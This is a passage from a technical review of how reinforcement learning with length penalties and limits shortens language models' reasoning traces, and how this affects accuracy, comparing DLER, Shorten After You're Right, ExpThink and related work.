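NVIDIA also raised the upper clipping threshold, which had been blocking updates to words that often open a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". With both changes, length still settled near 2,000 tokens, half the limit. It rose again only when the researchers added dynamic sampling, which replaces problems that the model always solves or always fails.

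NVIDIA attributes the stall to overfitting on easy problems. Later in training, the model solved nearly 40% of the batch on all 16 rollouts, usually with short answers. This explanation can't be quite right, because a problem with 16 correct rollouts has zero advantage, even after NVIDIA's normalization. Problems that the model nearly always solves can still push it toward shorter answers, since the one failure may be the response that ran too long, but dynamic sampling keeps those problems. It does change the number of useful problems in each update. If only half of a batch carries a signal, filling the other half with useful problems doubles the evidence about where extra tokens help. The run without dynamic sampling may therefore have been improving more slowly and not have stalled.

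Part of the rise may also come from a change in which problems are averaged. NVIDIA's curves show response length per training batch. If the researchers calculated it after filtering, the average would rise as easy problems dropped out, even if no individual problem got a longer answer. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this some support. Dynamic sampling produced batches with longer responses than uniform sampling did, but the problem statements in those batches, which the model does not influence, were also longer.

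A run without dynamic sampling showed no such rise. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained the 1.5B model for 4,380 steps with an outcome reward and a fixed limit of about 15,000 tokens. Average length fell from around 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 by step 1,000 and stayed there. The limit was much looser than NVIDIA's, which could also explain the difference.

### How short the finished models are

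NVIDIA tested the models with 16 samples per problem and a limit of 32,000 tokens. Minerva contains quantitative science problems, and OlympiadBench contains olympiad problems.

| Test set | 1.5B: tokens | 1.5B: accuracy | 7B: tokens | 7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,500 → 1,652 | 84.3% → 87.0% | 3,999 → 1,634 | 93.6% → 94.2% |
| AIME24 | 16,916 → 3,551 | 29.8% → 34.4% | 13,241 → 3,230 | 55.4% → 55.6% |
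| AMC | 10,967 → 2,537 | 62.0% → 70.5% | 7,461 → 2,512 | 82.9% → 84.4% |
| Minerva | 7,494 → 2,029 | 38.4% → 43.6% | 5,199 → 2,058 | 49.8% → 53.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 11,620 → 2,563 | 44.1% → 48.3% | 8,837 → 2,592 | 58.2% → 60.5% |

Both models stayed below 4,000 tokens on average even when they were allowed to write eight times as much. By contrast, the same 1.5B model still averaged 8,301 tokens on AIME24 after Hou and colleagues trained it under a 4,000-token limit.

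The rise in length in NVIDIA's run differs from regrowth after a limit is removed because the limit still caps it. If the 7B model's average over the five test sets had dropped from its original 7,747 tokens to 2,000 and then climbed all the way to 4,000, the model would have lost 35% of the saving. SIRI's models, whose limit doubled, lost between 56% and 94% of theirs.

The cause may be much the same, though. Once most rollouts fit within the limit, longer ones can become more common if they are correct more often, until they start to hit the limit. If so, the limit stopped responses from growing in *DLER*, and they would probably grow further without it. Chen and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, saw a smaller rise under an unchanged limit of 8,000 tokens, and growth sped up once they raised the limit.

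### Waiting until the model is accurate

A permanent penalty can start gently. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You're Right*, add a length term to the ordinary reward:

$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if correct and } L \le L_{\min} + \tau \\ 0.5 - \dfrac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}} & \text{if correct and longer} \\ 0 & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ are the lengths of the shortest and longest correct rollouts for the problem, and $\tau$ is a tolerance of 50 to 200 tokens. If correct rollouts have 500, 650, 900 and 1,300 tokens and the tolerance is 200, they get 0.5, 0.5, 0 and −0.5 respectively. The term is zero for every response unless the batch's accuracy is within a few percentage points of the best batch accuracy so far.

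The condition is looser than the title suggests, because it checks only whether accuracy has dropped. A model with a steady accuracy of 10% would satisfy it. In practice, the penalty was often off early in training. It became active more often as accuracy steadied, and length then fell.

Yuan and colleagues tested it on logic puzzles and in three mathematics training setups, each with a control that had no penalty. The table gives average length over training, then length at the final checkpoint.

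| Setup | No penalty | Delayed penalty | Accuracy, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 1,477; 2,632 | 889; 535 | 79%; 93% |
| DeepScaleR | 2,523; 3,072 | 1,692; 1,700 | 47.2%; 48.0% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 746; 840 | 660; 670 | 43.0%; 42.9% |
| SimpleRL-Reason | 703; 791 | 554; 620 | 42.2%; 43.9% |

The delayed penalty barely reduced accuracy. The gain on logic puzzles is large, but most of the gain with SimpleRL-Reason came from solving two more AIME questions. All four controls ended with longer responses than their training average, which suggests that length was growing without the penalty. With SimpleRL-Reason, the penalized model also ended 12% above its average. Its responses may have grown despite the penalty, although Yuan and colleagues may have measured the two figures on different problems.

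### Short answers the model already finds

A model may be able to answer much more briefly than its average response length suggests. In *ExpThink*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed a model for about 55 training steps, and its average response shortened only from about 8,000 tokens to 6,300. They also recorded the shortest correct response to each problem so far, and the average of these records fell from about 5,500 tokens to 1,000. This shows that average length changes slowly even when much shorter correct answers are already turning up. It doesn't show that the model could reliably answer in 1,000 tokens, because a record can only fall and may reflect one lucky attempt.

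Bian and colleagues used the record as a length target. A correct response earns 1 if it is no more than 10% longer than the record and 0.5 if it is longer, while a wrong response earns 0. The target falls whenever the model beats it and never rises. With this reward, the distilled 7B model's training responses shortened from about 6,600 tokens to 1,800 in 300 steps and did not become long again.

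The compressed model could still write long responses. Bian and colleagues sampled 512 responses to each AIME24 problem from the 1.5B model before and after compression. The average length fell from 12,300 tokens to 5,500, but the standard deviation for a single problem rose from 29% of the average to 66%, which is roughly 3,600 tokens in both cases. Responses of 9,000 tokens would therefore still be fairly common, and if they were correct more often than short ones, an outcome reward could immediately begin to favour them.

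### What permanent pressure costs

Compression papers usually compare accuracy with the model before training, which is an easy baseline to beat. *ExpThink* reports a small gain on AIME24 for the 1.5B model, from 27.9% to 28.8%. But when Bian and colleagues made the length penalty milder by raising the reward for long correct answers from 0.5 to 0.7, the model scored 35.8%, about 7 points more than with the default, and used 7,557 tokens instead of 5,350. When they lowered the reward to 0.3, accuracy fell to 16.9%. Similarly, the 34.4% in *DLER* is an improvement on the original 1.5B model, but He and colleagues reached 52.6% with their looser limit. Their run was long, so the limit can't explain the whole gap.

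The models in *DLER* also lost some variety. The original 7B model and its compressed version solve about the same share of AIME24 problems with one attempt. With 16 attempts, the original finds at least one correct answer to 83.3% of the problems and the compressed model to 75.2%. The compressed model needs 256 attempts to reach 83.3%, although it completes them in 85 seconds per problem, while the original takes 221 seconds for its 16. NVIDIA emphasizes this time saving, which matters to users. The gap at 16 attempts matters for further training because it suggests that the compressed model rarely tries approaches that some problems need. He and colleagues likewise report that an explicit length penalty can reduce accuracy by collapsing exploration.

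Better-designed penalties avoid much of this loss. In *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026), a simple length penalty often removed the most tokens but earned much less reward, while a method that targets unused reasoning steps beat plain GRPO on both length and reward. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) varied the strength of one penalty on 1.5B models. As the penalty weakened, accuracy improved at first and then levelled off while responses kept getting longer, so a moderate penalty achieved most of the accuracy gain with shorter responses. Wu and colleagues cut off only extremely long responses, and only on problems where every rollout is correct, which leaves harder problems unaffected. Yuan and colleagues provide the most convincing results because they compare penalized models with controls trained in the same way. However, their models wrote a few thousand tokens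 at most, so the same penalty might do more harm to a model that needs long traces.

With some rewards, the length penalty can't realistically be removed. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes a model whose response length stayed stable with a length penalty but grew uncontrollably in a separate run without one. Under plain GRPO, its responses shrank to almost nothing. The growth therefore came from the rest of the reward, which favoured longer responses.

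### No run without the limit

None of *DLER*, *Shorten After You're Right* and *ExpThink* reports a later stage of training without pressure to shorten responses. NVIDIA trained for another 150 steps, but with a tighter limit of 2,000 tokens on problems the model usually solved. Average length fell by a further 15% for the 1.5B model and 10% for the 7B model. Yuan and colleagues' penalty switches off whenever accuracy drops, but they don't report length separately for those batches.

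*ExpThink* may contain an accidental test of loosening the length penalty partway through training. Bian and colleagues resumed the run with the milder penalty from an earlier checkpoint, so its curve begins at step 230. If that checkpoint came from the main run, the resumed run's longer responses would be regrowth. But Bian and colleagues don't say which run the checkpoint came from, and the resumed run may have used the milder penalty from the start and been interrupted.

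NVIDIA researchers found a way to recover accuracy without lifting the limit. Training under a 6,000-token limit cut an 8B model's average length from 5,996 tokens to 2,735 and its AIME24 accuracy from 66.4% to 63.5%. Without further training, the researchers took the largest quarter of the changes to the model's weights, scaled them down to 70% and added them to the original model. Accuracy rose to 66.7% and average length to 3,237 tokens, which reversed about 15% of the reduction in length.
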